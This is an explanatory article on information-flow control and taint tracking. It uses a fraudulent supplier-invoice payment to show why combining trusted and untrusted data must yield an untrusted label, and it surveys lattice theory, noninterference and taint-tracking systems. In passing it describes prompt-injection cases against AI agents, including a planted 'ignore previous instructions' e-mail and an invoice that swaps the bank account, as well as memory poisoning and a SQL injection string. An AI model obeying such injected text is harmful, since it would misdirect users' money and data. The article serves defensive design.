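# Why combining tainted and clean data must give a tainted result: the anti-laundering rule in information-flow control

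## Taint, labels and what laundering means

Information-flow control is a branch of computer security that deals with where data travels in a system and what it may affect. A system that uses it attaches a label to each piece of data, carries the labels through every operation, and checks them before doing anything consequential. The central rule is that a value computed from trusted and untrusted inputs is untrusted. Computer scientists worked out the theory in the 1970s, with government and military files as a standard example. In the 2020s researchers began applying it to AI assistants that read e-mails and web pages and act on what they read.

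### A payment to a supplier

Suppose a company has an AI assistant that pays its bills, and an employee asks it to pay the latest invoice from Northfield Paper, a supplier. The assistant checks the company's supplier record, which only finance staff can edit. The record lists Northfield as approved and shows €4,200 outstanding. The invoice came by e-mail, to an address anyone can write to. Because suppliers sometimes change banks, the assistant takes the account number from the invoice. It then combines the information from both sources into a single instruction to pay Northfield €4,200 into the account on the invoice.

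Now suppose a fraudster wrote the e-mail. The supplier is real and the amount is right, but the account belongs to the fraudster. If the system treats the combined instruction as trusted because the supplier's name and the amount came from the company record, the payment goes through. Finance staff had approved the supplier, but nobody had approved the account number, and the other two fields being correct makes no difference because the account number determines where the money goes.

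Girrens and Wang (2026) use nearly the same case in *SPA*, a design for assistants that keep information between requests. Their user has an assistant fetch an invoice on Monday and pay it on Tuesday, and the invoice contains an account number the attacker chose. They point out that this attack needs no malicious instruction, because the assistant can carry out exactly the steps the user wanted and still pay the wrong person. *A2AS* (2025), a proposed set of security controls for AI agents, describes a cruder version. The attacker hides an instruction inside a legitimate-looking invoice, and the assistant obeys it by replacing the vendor's account number with the attacker's.

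### Labels, sources and sinks

A label is a mark attached to data that shows how far the data is trusted or who may read it. The Northfield case needs only two labels. "Trusted" marks data that only authorised people could have written, and "untrusted" marks data that an outsider could have written or influenced. Taint is another word for the untrusted label, and tainted data carries that label. Provenance is the fuller record of which sources a piece of data came from. A label reduces that record to a value that a program can compare in one step.

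A source is any point where labelled data enters the system, here the supplier database and the mailbox. A sink is an operation that must not act on tainted data, here the payment. In web applications, a typical source is a request parameter and a typical sink is a database query or a shell command (*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, 2026). AI agents need a longer list of sinks. The default policy in *SafeFlow* (2026), a system for tracking data among cooperating agents, covers sending data outside, running code, running privileged commands and destructive writes.

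Someone has to decide which label the data from each source gets, and these labels are usually coarse. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a blog post on adding labels to real products, describes how GitHub's connector for AI agents labels files and issues from public code repositories as untrusted and public, and those from private repositories as trusted and private. This policy can wrongly label text as trusted if someone pasted it into a private repository from outside. But a program can apply the policy every time, because it doesn't require judging individual files.

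Each GitHub item gets two labels because both its integrity and its confidentiality need protecting. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) defines integrity as "what sources influenced this data?" and confidentiality as "who may observe this data?" The two vary independently. In the threat model of *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), a search of a corporate database returns trusted, confidential data, while a search of the public web returns untrusted, public data. The Northfield payment mixes both kinds. The company record is trusted but confidential, since competitors should not learn what the company owes and to whom. The fraudster's e-mail is untrusted but not confidential. An instruction built from the two takes the more restrictive label of each type, so it is untrusted and confidential.

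A finer confidentiality label can be the set of people allowed to read a document. Text based on two documents is then open only to people who could read both. In Microsoft's example, Alex's inbox holds sales figures from Priya and a question from Marco, who has no right to see the figures. A reply drafted from both e-mails has the readers {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the assistant may not send it to Marco on its own. For integrity, Costa and colleagues let a label be the set of people who could have written the data. Combining two items takes the union of their labels, because anyone who could have written either item could have influenced the result. Data becomes more restricted as its set of readers shrinks or its set of possible writers grows.

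### The join and the anti-laundering invariant

To combine labels, information-flow control arranges them in a lattice, an ordered set in which any two labels have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The smallest useful lattice for integrity has two labels, with trusted below untrusted, written trusted ⊑ untrusted. Untrusted is higher because higher labels carry more restrictions. Trusted data may go anywhere untrusted data may go, and also to some sinks that untrusted data may not reach.

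The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the lowest label at least as restricted as both. With two labels there are four cases.

| First input | Second input | Join | In the Northfield case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| trusted | trusted | trusted | The amount owed, less a discount also listed in the company record |
| trusted | untrusted | untrusted | The supplier's name from the record, with the account number from the e-mail |
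| untrusted | trusted | untrusted | The account number from the e-mail, with the supplier's name from the record |
| untrusted | untrusted | untrusted | The account number from one e-mail, with a due date from another |

Taint combines like a logical "or", so the result is tainted if any input is. The order and number of inputs don't matter. For example, a summary of ninety-nine company records and one outside e-mail is as untrusted as the e-mail.

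The anti-laundering invariant extends the table to any computation. In words: the label of a derived value is never less restricted than the label of any input, unless an authorised step lowers it. As a formula, if a system computes z from the inputs x₁ to xₙ, and ℓ(x) stands for the label of x, then

ℓ(z) ⊒ ℓ(x₁) ⊔ ℓ(x₂) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(xₙ).

A result must be at least as restricted as each of its inputs. A system may restrict it more than the inputs require, but the system then becomes somewhat less useful. Most systems use the join, which is the least restrictive label the rule allows. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give ℓz = ℓx ⊔ ℓy as the default for data derived from x and y. They describe it as a conservative over-approximation, because an input counts even if it had no visible effect on the output. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice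 Model of Secure Information Flow*, derived the join from a few consistency requirements.

The right-hand side of the formula does not depend on what the computation does, so the same rule covers copying, adding, translating and summarising. Because each step's output is at least as restricted as its inputs, no chain of steps can lower the label, whatever the last step does.

Laundering is any process that gives a trusted label to data influenced by an untrusted source without an authorised decision. The fraudulent payment laundered the account number, which was untrusted when it entered the instruction and became trusted only because it was placed beside data from the company record. If a finance clerk had phoned Northfield on a known number, confirmed the account and then marked it as trusted, that would have been endorsement, an authorised step that the invariant permits.

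With the invariant in force, a payment instruction made from a trusted name, a trusted amount and an untrusted account number is untrusted. If the system keeps a separate label for each field, the name and the amount stay trusted, and only the account number and the instruction as a whole are tainted. The payment tool's policy is to accept only trusted account numbers. Kolluri and colleagues write such a check as ℓ ⊑ π, where ℓ is the label of the argument and π is the highest label the policy allows. Here ℓ is untrusted and π is trusted, so the check fails and the system blocks the payment or asks a person, even if the invoice is genuine.

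### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

The assistant in the example is an agent, meaning a language model that calls tools in a loop. In the loop that Costa and colleagues describe, the application sends the model the conversation so far and a description of the available tools. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with particular arguments, such as `pay(supplier, amount, account)`. The model cannot run the function itself, so the application runs it, appends the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. The model's context is all the text it receives when it produces its next output.

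Because of that division of labour, every action passes through ordinary program code between the model's request and the tool. Label checks can run in this code, which can compare labels without calling the model. In the Northfield case, the context starts with the employee's request, and the supplier record and then the e-mail are added to it. By the time the model writes the payment call, the context is one long string that contains both trusted and untrusted text.

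Language models cannot reliably tell which parts of that string are instructions and which are data. Prompt injection exploits this. It is text in the data an agent reads that the model obeys as if it were an instruction from the user. Security researchers call it indirect when an attacker plants the text in a web page, file or e-mail for the agent to find. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a summary of recent project e-mails, one of which tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address.

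A fraudulent invoice can do harm in two ways. A false account number corrupts an argument of a payment the user asked for, and a hidden instruction can cause a payment the user never asked for. A filter that looks for suspicious commands may catch the hidden instruction but has almost no chance of catching the account number, which looks like any other. Both get the same label, because the label depends on how the e-mail arrived and not on its wording. Kolluri and colleagues make their guarantee conditional on appropriate labels and correctly specified policies. A mailbox mistakenly marked as trusted would let both attacks through.

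### Origin is not truth

A label records where data came from, not whether it is correct, so "untrusted" does not mean "probably false". Most invoices that reach a company by e-mail are genuine and have the right account number, but all of them are untrusted. The supplier record is trusted, even though a clerk may have mistyped the amount.

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) makes this distinction for a system that stores an assistant's memories. The system gives each memory a trust level based on the channel it arrived on, without judging its content. Because the label ignores content, a program can assign it without anyone first knowing the right answer, but the label cannot be a complete defence.

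Karunanidhi's experiments show what goes wrong when a system confuses the two ideas, in either direction. The attack placed plain false statements in an assistant's memory, such as that the user has 15 Spotify playlists when the true number is 20. A screening program that read the content of each new memory caught most prompt injections in a separate test, but it refused none of the 360 false statements. They contained nothing suspicious, and to catch the playlist error, a screener would have needed to know the true number already. When false statements made up 1.2% of the stored material, the assistant's accuracy on a standard memory test fell from 85% to 30%.

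The opposite mistake is to treat untrusted material as worthless. Karunanidhi also tried heavily penalizing memories from untrusted channels whenever the assistant searched its store. On 120 questions whose answers had arrived through untrusted channels, the penalty excluded all the useful evidence, and accuracy dropped to about 4%. The anti-laundering invariant allows the assistant to read the Northfield invoice, quote it and use it to draft a payment for someone to approve. It only requires the taint to stay attached, so that the check at the payment tool can use it.

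### Where the names come from

The term "laundering" comes from money laundering, in which criminals pass their proceeds through legitimate businesses to hide where the money came from. Older security literature usually applies the term to secrets. In *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017) describe stopping an adversary from "laundering confidential data through existing declassification operations", where declassification is an authorised step that lets more people read data. Sabelfeld and Myers had earlier used "laundering attacks" in *A Model for Delimited Information Release* for the same kind of abuse, in which an attacker makes a legitimate release mechanism reveal more than its designers intended.

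Cecchetti and colleagues discuss a small program, due to Wittbold and Johnson, that can leak a secret even though each step looks innocent. The program picks a random secret bit x and sends it to H, a party with access to secrets. It then reads a bit y from H and publishes x ⊕ y, where ⊕ gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. Because x is random and unknown to outsiders, the published bit should reveal nothing about y. But H knows x, so it can leak another secret bit z by sending y = z ⊕ x. The program then publishes x ⊕ z ⊕ x, which is z.

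Recent work on agents applies "laundering" to integrity, the sense that matters for the Northfield payment. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) defines "semantic laundering" as a rewording by a language model, such as a summary or a translation, that leaves the text with fewer taints. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses its title phrase for cases where an assistant stores something from a web page and later treats it as the user's own history. The programming language Perl has had taint checking for decades, and its manual states the familiar rule as "one tainted value taints the whole expression". But the manual uses "laundering" for the deliberate, permitted cleaning of data by a programmer who has checked it. This older usage is closer to endorsement.

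The invariant has no agreed name either. Researchers in the lattice tradition use the term label join. Others call the propagation of taint or trust monotone, meaning that it moves in only one direction. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes its trust levels as "monotone by design", and in *SafeFlow* propagation is monotone until an explicit release rule applies. Xu and colleagues call their version non-amplification, because a summary may preserve information but must not raise the authority of its source. Louck's *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) uses a closely related term, non-malleable authority, which means that no transformation available to an attacker can increase what a stored item is allowed to do unless the user or another trusted party consents.

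The notation can also mislead a reader who moves between these papers, because some of them rank trusted above untrusted and combine labels by taking the minimum. Xu and colleagues limit the authority of each claim in a memory to that of the least authoritative source supporting it. *APPA* (2026), another label-tracking system for agents, combines two labels (R, t) and (R′, t′), each a set of readers and a trust level, into (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′)). If trusted is 1 and untrusted is 0, then min(1, 0) = 0, so the result is untrusted, as in the second row of the join table with the scale reversed.

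## Why the result takes the most restricted label

In the Northfield payment, one field from an e-mail makes the whole instruction untrusted, although everything else in it came from the company's own records. Denning showed in 1976 that more lenient rules forbid a program to copy certain data while permitting other operations that produce exactly the same copy. A rule that went by where most of the data came from would have this flaw.

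### Denning's model

Denning wanted a model that made it easy to decide whether a system is secure. Other researchers had recently shown that, for access rights in general, it may be impossible to decide whether a right will ever leak to a given program. Her model has storage objects, which range from single variables to files, and processes, which move information between them. It also has a set of security classes (her term for labels), a flow relation and a class-combining operator.

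The flow relation A → B means that the policy permits information of class A to flow into an object of class B. This is the same relation as A ⊑ B, so trusted → untrusted holds and untrusted → trusted does not. For Denning, information flows from A to B whenever information in A affects the value of information in B, and copying is the simplest case.

Denning's class-combining operator, ⊕, takes two classes and gives the class of anything computed from a value of each. She assumes that the resulting class doesn't depend on the order or grouping of the inputs, or on which function the program applies. Adding two numbers and multiplying them, for example, give results of the same class. She still has to show that ⊕ is the join. If a program stores f(a, b) in c, and a, b and c have classes A, B and C, then security requires A ⊕ B → C.

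Denning's main tool is a consistency requirement. A policy that permits certain flows must also permit any flow they imply. For example, if a program may copy a into b and then b into c, it must also be allowed to copy a straight into c, because the outcome is the same. Without consistency, she writes, it would be possible to "masquerade insecure operations as secure ones", which is close to what later authors call laundering.

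Consistency already determines most of the flow relation. Information must be allowed to flow from a class to itself, because the statement a := a changes nothing. The relation must also be transitive, because copying a to b and then b to c moves information from a to c. For practical reasons, Denning also treats two classes as one if information may flow both ways between them. These properties make the classes a partially ordered set. She also assumes that there are finitely many classes, including a lowest one that can be assigned to constants in the program text.

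Transitivity is the most debatable of these properties. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) describes an organisation where secret information may flow to a sanitising process, and from there to the public, but not directly to the public. Designers usually treat such cases as exceptions outside the lattice. The finance clerk who phones Northfield before marking an account number as trusted is another such exception.

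### Adding zero

Suppose a policy forbids copying a into c but permits c := a + b, perhaps because b is harmless. When b = 0, the addition puts the value of a in c, so the program has made the forbidden copy through a permitted addition. To be consistent, a policy that permits the addition must also permit the copy. So A must be able to flow wherever A ⊕ B can flow, which means A → A ⊕ B. The same argument with a = 0 gives B → A ⊕ B. The class of the result, A ⊕ B, is therefore an upper bound of the input classes A and B.

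The same trick works for integrity, with text in place of numbers. Let a be the text of the fraudster's e-mail, let b be a trusted string, and let c be a variable whose contents the payment tool will accept. The policy forbids copying a into c. Suppose it permitted c := a + b, where + now joins two strings end to end. A programmer could then set b to the empty string, which is a constant written in the program, so nothing is more trusted. After the assignment, c would hold the fraudster's exact text with a trusted label. The same could easily happen to any text by accident, for instance when a program fills in a template whose standard greeting someone has left blank.

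A rule that labelled every result untrusted would also pass this test, but it would be useless. Denning therefore needs a second argument, to show that the result's class is the *least* upper bound. Suppose A and B may each flow to C, and let c, c1 and c2 all have class C. Consider this program:

```
c1 := a
c2 := b
c  := c1 * c2
```

The policy permits the first two assignments, and the third combines two values of class C and stores the result in the same class. At the end, c contains information derived from both a and b. Since the program can move the combination into C in steps, a consistent policy must also permit it in a single step, so A ⊕ B → C. This holds for every class C that both A and B may flow to. A ⊕ B is therefore the lowest class above both, which is the join, A ⊔ B.

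For the Northfield payment, this means that a sink that accepts the supplier's name and the amount separately must also accept text that combines them. Without that guarantee, a system could label a combination of two trusted fields as untrusted, and even a payment built entirely from the company record might fail.

The three-assignment program relies on the assumption that combining two items of one class produces nothing more sensitive than that class. In Denning's example of a database with names in one class and salaries in another, the (name, salary) pairs can have a higher class than either list, but anyone cleared for both lists is also cleared for the pairs. So an employer cannot use the lattice to let a clerk see both lists but not who earns what. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, call the inference of unauthorised information from authorised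 information the aggregation problem, and they also leave it outside their model. A similar problem can arise with integrity. If a program takes the amount owed to Northfield and another supplier's account number from the company record and combines them into a payment instruction, the instruction is labelled trusted even though the payment is wrong.

### Proof for straight-line programs

Denning's argument shows that a consistent policy must use the join, but not what a trusted label guarantees about the data. Goguen and Meseguer supplied that property, noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if what the first group does, using certain commands, has no effect on what the second group sees. This means that deleting the first group's uses of those commands from any sequence of commands must leave the second group's output unchanged. In one of their examples, which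 concerns integrity, the commands are those that create, change or delete a file, and noninterference means that nobody can use them to alter what a particular user reads from that file.

For programs, it is easier to compare two runs, as *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis* (Volpano, Smith and Irvine, 1996) does. In integrity terms, if the same program runs twice with identical trusted inputs, every result labelled trusted must be the same both times, whatever the untrusted inputs are. In the Northfield case, one run might get the genuine invoice and the other the fraudster's.

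Volpano and colleagues chose this test because Denning had given only intuitive arguments that her method for checking programs was correct, and later proofs were circular. Those proofs attached a label to each value as the program ran, then showed that the checking method agreed with the labels. They would not have revealed a mistake in the rule for updating the labels. The test avoids this problem by comparing the values themselves across two runs.

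The proof is short for a straight-line program, which is a list of assignments that run in order, without branches or loops. Each step has the form z := f(y₁, …, yₙ), and the system gives z a label at least as restricted as the join of the labels of y₁ to yₙ. The claim is that after any number of steps, the two runs agree on every value with a trusted label.

Before the first step, the claim is true by assumption. Suppose it is true after k steps, and the next step computes z.

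- If z gets the untrusted label, the claim doesn't concern z, and the other values have not changed.
- If z gets the trusted label, then y₁ to yₙ must all be trusted, since a single untrusted input would have made the join untrusted. The two runs therefore agree on all of them. Both runs apply the same function to the same values, so they get the same z.

Either way the claim is true after k + 1 steps, and by induction it is true at the end of the program.

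The proof assumes that a function always gives the same result for the same inputs. Volpano and colleagues point out that a random number generator breaks their theorem, because two runs with the same inputs can differ. One repair is to treat the random numbers as extra trusted inputs that are the same in both runs. The proof also assumes that both runs execute the same steps. In a program with branches, untrusted data can influence which steps run, and taint can spread that way. Volpano and colleagues' theorem covers branches and loops with additional rules. Snelting and Wasserrab (2008), in *A Correctness Proof for the Volpano/Smith Security Typing System*, gave a computer-checked proof for a simple language with loops.

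So the invariant is sufficient for noninterference in straight-line code. It is also necessary for any rule that depends only on the input labels and not on the function. Suppose such a rule sometimes gives a result a less restricted label than one of its inputs, yᵢ. Let f be the function that returns yᵢ and discards its other inputs, so the result is a copy of yᵢ. With only two labels, yᵢ must be untrusted and the copy trusted. If the program runs twice with different values of yᵢ, a trusted result differs between the runs, so noninterference fails.

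Functions like this one are common. A payment tool, for example, has to pick out the account number from an instruction and ignore the rest when it fills in the destination of a transfer. Denning's addition with b = 0 also returns one input unchanged, but in that case the function is fixed and the value of b is chosen so that it doesn't change the sum.

### Three lenient rules

Suppose the assistant writes a ten-sentence payment note. Nine sentences come from the supplier record, and the one containing the account number comes from the e-mail. The payment tool reads the note, extracts the account number and pays. The table compares the join with three more lenient rules. The average counts trusted as 0 and untrusted as 1.

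| Rule | Label of the note | What the payment tool does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Join | untrusted | Blocks the payment or asks a person |
| Clean wins: one trusted input makes the result trusted | trusted | Pays the fraudster |
| Majority | trusted, by nine sentences to one | Pays the fraudster |
| Average | 0.1 | Pays the fraudster if the limit is above 0.1 |

"Clean wins" is the worst of these rules, since a single trusted sentence would get a note of any length labeled clean. The majority and average rules at least account for the amount of untrusted text, but the danger doesn't depend on it. The fraudster needs only one account number to redirect the money, however much other text surrounds it.

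A stricter limit doesn't make averaging safe. If the tool accepts only notes that score below 0.05, it rejects this one. But adding eleven more sentences from the supplier record lowers the score to 1/21, or about 0.048, and the payment goes through with the same account number. Enough padding will get the note under any limit above zero. With a limit of zero, the tool accepts only notes in which every sentence is trusted, which is the same rule as the join. Graded labels may still be useful for other purposes, such as deciding which results a person should look at first, but a low average does not guarantee noninterference.

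### Order, grouping and repetition

The average also depends on the order of the sentences. Suppose a program builds the note one sentence at a time, each time averaging the label so far with the new sentence's label. If the account number comes first, the nine clean sentences after it halve the score nine times, leaving 1/512, or about 0.002. If the account number comes last, the score is 0.5, even though the note contains the same ten sentences.

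Under majority voting, the result's label depends on how the items are grouped. If five of nine items are untrusted, a single vote makes the result untrusted. But if the program first summarises the items in groups of three, with three untrusted items in one group and one in each of the others, the votes within the groups give one untrusted summary and two trusted ones. A vote among the summaries then makes the final result trusted. An attacker who could influence the grouping could therefore launder data without changing any of it.

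The join has neither problem, because a least upper bound depends only on which labels occur among the inputs:

- Order doesn't matter: A ⊔ B = B ⊔ A.
- Grouping doesn't matter: (A ⊔ B) ⊔ C = A ⊔ (B ⊔ C).
- Repetition doesn't matter: A ⊔ A = A.

Denning uses associativity and commutativity to show that a policy must treat (a * b) * c and b * (c * a) alike. Together with idempotence, these properties also make labels easy to maintain. A system can keep one running label for a document and join in the label of each new piece without tracking which pieces it has already counted, because reading the same e-mail twice affects the label no more than reading it once.

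Transitivity keeps labels from falling along a chain of operations, however long. If ℓ(x) ⊑ ℓ(y) and ℓ(y) ⊑ ℓ(z), then ℓ(x) ⊑ ℓ(z).

In a partial order where some pairs of labels lack a join, two labels might have several upper bounds but no least one, and the system would have to choose among them. Smith, in *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis*, gives a related reason for using a lattice. Programmers prefer to label a few important variables and let software work out the rest. Software can do this efficiently over a lattice, but over arbitrary partial orders the problem is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. Costa and colleagues note that their system for agents needs only joins, not greatest lower bounds.

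### Integrity as the dual of secrecy

Denning's examples are about secrets. Kenneth Biba presented the corresponding model for integrity, known as the Biba model, in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force.

MITRE's motivating case was a database of interstate transport routes. Many ordinary programs use it, so it can't be secret, but military logistics would depend on it in a national emergency, so hardly anyone should be able to change it. Secrecy levels alone protect it poorly. In Bell and LaPadula's standard secrecy model, a program may read only data at or below its own level and write only data at or above it. These rules stop secrets from moving down, but they also let only the lowest-level programs write to a lowest-level database, and those may be the least vetted programs on the machine.

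The Biba model gives each object a separate integrity level, based on how much damage sabotaging it could do. The version that MITRE calls strict integrity reverses both secrecy rules. A program may read only data at or above its own integrity level, and write only data at or below it. MITRE's report proves that data can't pass from one object to another with a higher integrity level under these rules. Suppose data passes from object o₁ through program s₁ to object o₂, then through s₂ to o₃, and so on. Each program's level is no higher than that of the object it reads, and each object's level is no higher than that of the program that writes it, so the last object's level is no higher than the first's. Another of MITRE's policies, the low-water mark, allows a program to read low-integrity data but lowers the program's level when it does.

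MITRE puts high integrity at the top of the lattice, but Sandhu points out that this is only a convention. Inverting the integrity lattice makes information flow upward, as it does for secrecy, so a mechanism that enforces one model can enforce the other after relabelling. Secrecy and integrity still need separate labels, because if a system used one label for both, a program could read and write only objects with exactly its own label, and nothing could flow between classes.

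Confidentiality and integrity are not completely symmetric. Purdue University's *Access Control* lecture slides note that a program can't leak a secret it has never read, but it can produce bad data without reading any. For example, a program that adds up trusted invoices incorrectly will get the same wrong total in both runs of a noninterference test, and the total will keep its trusted label.

### Why reader sets shrink and writer sets grow

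When labels are sets of people, reader sets intersect and writer sets unite, and the necessity proof explains both operations.

Someone who may read only one of the two items must not see the result, because the function that combines them might return the other item. Someone who may read both could have computed the result alone, so showing it to them reveals nothing new. The result is therefore safe to show to everyone who may read both items, and no one else.

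The same function explains why the label takes the union of writers, since whoever wrote the item it returns has determined the result. Anyone who could not have written either item could not have influenced the result through them, so the union includes nobody unnecessarily.

Both operations are lattice joins, but the orders are opposite because a label is more restricted when it has fewer readers or more writers. The least restricted reader set that respects both inputs' limits is the largest set contained in both, their intersection. For writers, it is the smallest set that contains both, their union. The set of everyone is at the bottom of the reader lattice, where it means the data is public, and at the top of the writer lattice, where it means anyone could have tampered with the data. In the Northfield case, only finance staff can write to the supplier record, but anyone can write to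 the mailbox. The union is everyone, so a payment tool that requires all possible writers to be finance staff rejects the instruction.

### Multiplying by zero

One obvious objection is that the rule labels some results untrusted even when untrusted data cannot affect them. Suppose Northfield's invoice claims a late fee of €300, and the company's own records set the share of late fees it pays at 0%. The assistant computes 0 × 300 = 0. The answer would be 0 whatever number a fraudster wrote on the invoice, so the e-mail has no influence on it. The join still labels the answer untrusted, and if the assistant adds it to the €4,200 from the supplier record, the total becomes untrusted too.

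The objection is correct, and it shows that the rule is sound but not exact. A sound rule never gives a trusted label to a value that untrusted data could have changed. An exact rule also gives a trusted label to every value that untrusted data could not have changed. The necessity proof applies only to rules that ignore the function, so a rule that recognises multiplication could label this answer trusted without violating noninterference.

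Such an exception is safe only if the zero itself is trusted. If the supplier record supplies the 4,200 and the e-mail supplies a "multiplier" of 0, the product is again 0, but the fraudster has decided that Northfield gets nothing. Even then, the exception can fail in standard floating-point arithmetic, where zero times infinity gives a special value called "not a number". If the late-fee field can hold infinity, whoever wrote the invoice can change the answer even when the zero is trusted.

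Another exception is x − x, which is always 0 for ordinary integers, but a system that sees only two untrusted inputs doesn't know that they are the same variable. No algorithm can decide for every possible program whether a given input affects the output, so a list of exceptions will never be complete. MITRE noted in 1977 that a detailed analysis of the computation can refine an estimate of how far low-integrity data might have corrupted a file. Without such an analysis, Sandhu writes, one must assume the worst case, that every potential flow actually occurs. Goguen and Meseguer complained that this leaves analysts with many flows to examine that can't happen in practice.

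How precise a label can be depends on how well someone understands the function. For multiplication, a programmer can write down the exception and prove it safe. Nobody has a comparable description of how a language model reads ten sentences and writes an eleventh, and Costa and colleagues label the model's response with the join of the labels on everything it received.

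## How running programs carry taint through operations

An ordinary program runs as a sequence of small operations with definite inputs and outputs, while a language model processes its whole context at once. A tracking system can therefore apply the join to a program one operation at a time. It stores a shadow tag alongside each value to hold that value's label, computes each result's tag from the operands' tags, and checks the tags at every sink. Security researchers call this taint tracking or dynamic taint analysis.

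With only two labels, a tag needs a single bit, 0 for trusted and 1 for untrusted.

### A database query, line by line

Suppose the company that buys from Northfield has a web page where suppliers can look up what it owes them. A visitor types a supplier's name into a form, and this program builds the database query, with + joining strings end to end:

```
1  start := "SELECT owed FROM suppliers WHERE name = '"
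2  name  := form_field("supplier")
3  name  := uppercase(name)
4  query := start + name
5  query := query + "'"
6  name  := "DONE"
7  run_query(query)
```

If the visitor types a supplier's name, the database returns one amount. But a visitor who types `x' OR 'a' = 'a` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns the amount owed to every supplier. The tags change as follows.

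| Line | How the system sets or uses the tag | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Constants in the program are trusted | `start` is trusted |
| 2 | The web form is a source | `name` is untrusted |
| 3 | The result takes its operand's tag | `name` is untrusted |
| 4 | trusted ⊔ untrusted | `query` is untrusted |
| 5 | untrusted ⊔ trusted | `query` is untrusted |
| 6 | Constants in the program are trusted | `name` is trusted |
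| 7 | The sink checks the tag of `query` | The system stops the program |

Line 6 shows that a tag belongs to a value, not a variable. Overwriting `name` with a constant clears its tag, but `query` already contains the visitor's text and keeps its own tag. The check at line 7 fails even for an honest visitor, so a real program would have to make the name safe and deliberately lower its label first.

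### Tagging the whole process

The coarsest design doesn't tag individual values inside a program at all. Under MITRE's low-water-mark policy, the running process carries a tag, and so does each file or other object. When the process reads an object, its own label becomes the join of the two:

ℓ(process) := ℓ(process) ⊔ ℓ(object).

From then on, the process may write only to objects at least as restricted as itself. On MITRE's inverted scale, the process drops to the lowest level it has read from, which explains the policy's name.

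An accounting program that opens the fraudster's e-mail can no longer write to the supplier record, even to correct an unrelated figure. If it corrects the figure first and opens the e-mail afterwards, both steps succeed. The system does not track data inside the process, so code running there cannot remove the taint, but after one tainted read the system over-taints nearly everything. In *TaintDroid*, Enck, Gilbert and colleagues (2010) considered process labels too coarse for phones, where one app may handle the user's location, contacts and much else.

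### Perl's taint mode

In taint mode, Perl tags each scalar (a single string or number), so one element of an array can be tainted while its neighbour is clean. The sources include command-line arguments, environment variables and all file input. The sinks are commands that start a shell or change files, directories or processes. If a tainted value reaches a sink, the program stops with an error.

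In Perl, one tainted value taints the whole expression, which saves time because the operators don't each have to check their arguments. In one example from the manual, a line evaluates a tainted variable, discards the value and then runs a fixed, harmless command. Perl rejects the line, although the tainted value has no effect on the command. The manual's test for taint relies on this rule. It takes an empty substring of the data, appends it to a comment mark and tries to run the result. The resulting string contains none of the data, but Perl still refuses to run it if the data was tainted.

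Perl's taint tracking also has several documented exceptions. Perl never taints the keys of a hash, which is a table of values looked up by name, so a program that uses a tainted string as a key and reads the key back gets a clean copy. Perl doesn't check what a program prints. It also doesn't check the name of a function that a program calls through a variable, so an outsider who controls the variable may be able to choose a function that runs any command. The operator that picks one of two constants based on a tainted value gives a clean result, because Perl doesn't track taint through decisions. These gaps matter less because Perl's taint tracking is meant to catch mistakes by well-meaning programmers.

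### Tracking machine instructions

Compiled programs have no interpreter to keep their tags. *Dynamic Taint Analysis for Automatic Detection, Analysis, and Signature Generation of Exploits* (Newsome and Song, 2005) describes TaintCheck, which runs them inside an emulator that inserts tag-handling code before each instruction that moves data or does arithmetic. TaintCheck doesn't need the program's source code. Every byte of memory, including the registers, has a four-byte shadow, which is empty if the byte is clean. Otherwise, the shadow points to a record of the system call that brought the data in, with a copy of the data, so an analyst can trace an attack back to the input that caused it.

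TaintCheck treats data from the network as tainted. Its main sink is a jump, the instruction that tells the processor where in the program to continue. In a typical attack, an attacker sends a server more data than it has set aside space for, and the excess overwrites a stored return address with one the attacker chose. The attacker's bytes are still tainted when the processor tries to jump to the address they contain. By default, TaintCheck also checks format strings, which control how a program prints its output and which attackers can abuse to write to memory.

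In Newsome and Song's tests, TaintCheck detected all six attacks, including exploits against three real servers. It raised no false alarms on 158,855 recorded queries to a Princeton University name server. However, it slowed the compression of 15 megabytes of source code from 8.2 seconds to 305.

TaintCheck doesn't tag the processor's condition flags, which hold the outcomes of comparisons, because outside data normally influences a program's decisions. It also doesn't raise an alarm when a program uses a tainted address to read or write data, because programs often use outside data to pick an item from an array.

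### TaintDroid on phones

TaintDroid uses the same mechanism to protect secrets, watching for Android apps that send private data over the network. Most apps at the time ran in an interpreter, which let TaintDroid track variables instead of bytes. It stores a 32-bit tag next to each variable, with one bit for each kind of private data, so a value can be marked for both location and contacts. The join is a bitwise "or" of the tags. Each file has a single tag for all its contents, as does each message between apps.

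Enck and colleagues tested 30 popular apps with TaintDroid in May 2010. It flagged 105 connections, and they found no false positives when they inspected them. They judged 37 clearly legitimate, such as requests for a map of the user's surroundings, but half of the apps sent the user's location to advertising servers. On a processor-heavy benchmark, the phone ran only 14% slower with TaintDroid. TaintDroid doesn't track flows through a program's decisions, and it can't follow data that leaves the phone and comes back in a reply.

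### One tag for many values

TaintDroid stores a single tag for each array, file, or message. For example, if an app puts a harmless number in A[0] and the user's location in A[1], the whole array becomes tainted, and so does anything the app later reads from A[0].

Enck and colleagues accepted this over-tainting for messages because a shared tag was more secure. With separate tags, a malicious app could unpack a series of tagged numbers as one string and get their contents without all their tags. But the shared tag led the researchers to stop tracking one source in their experiments, the number that identifies a phone's subscriber. That number contains country and network codes, which Android uses as ordinary settings when it sends other data, so the codes tainted whole messages and the taint spread too far for the source to be usable.

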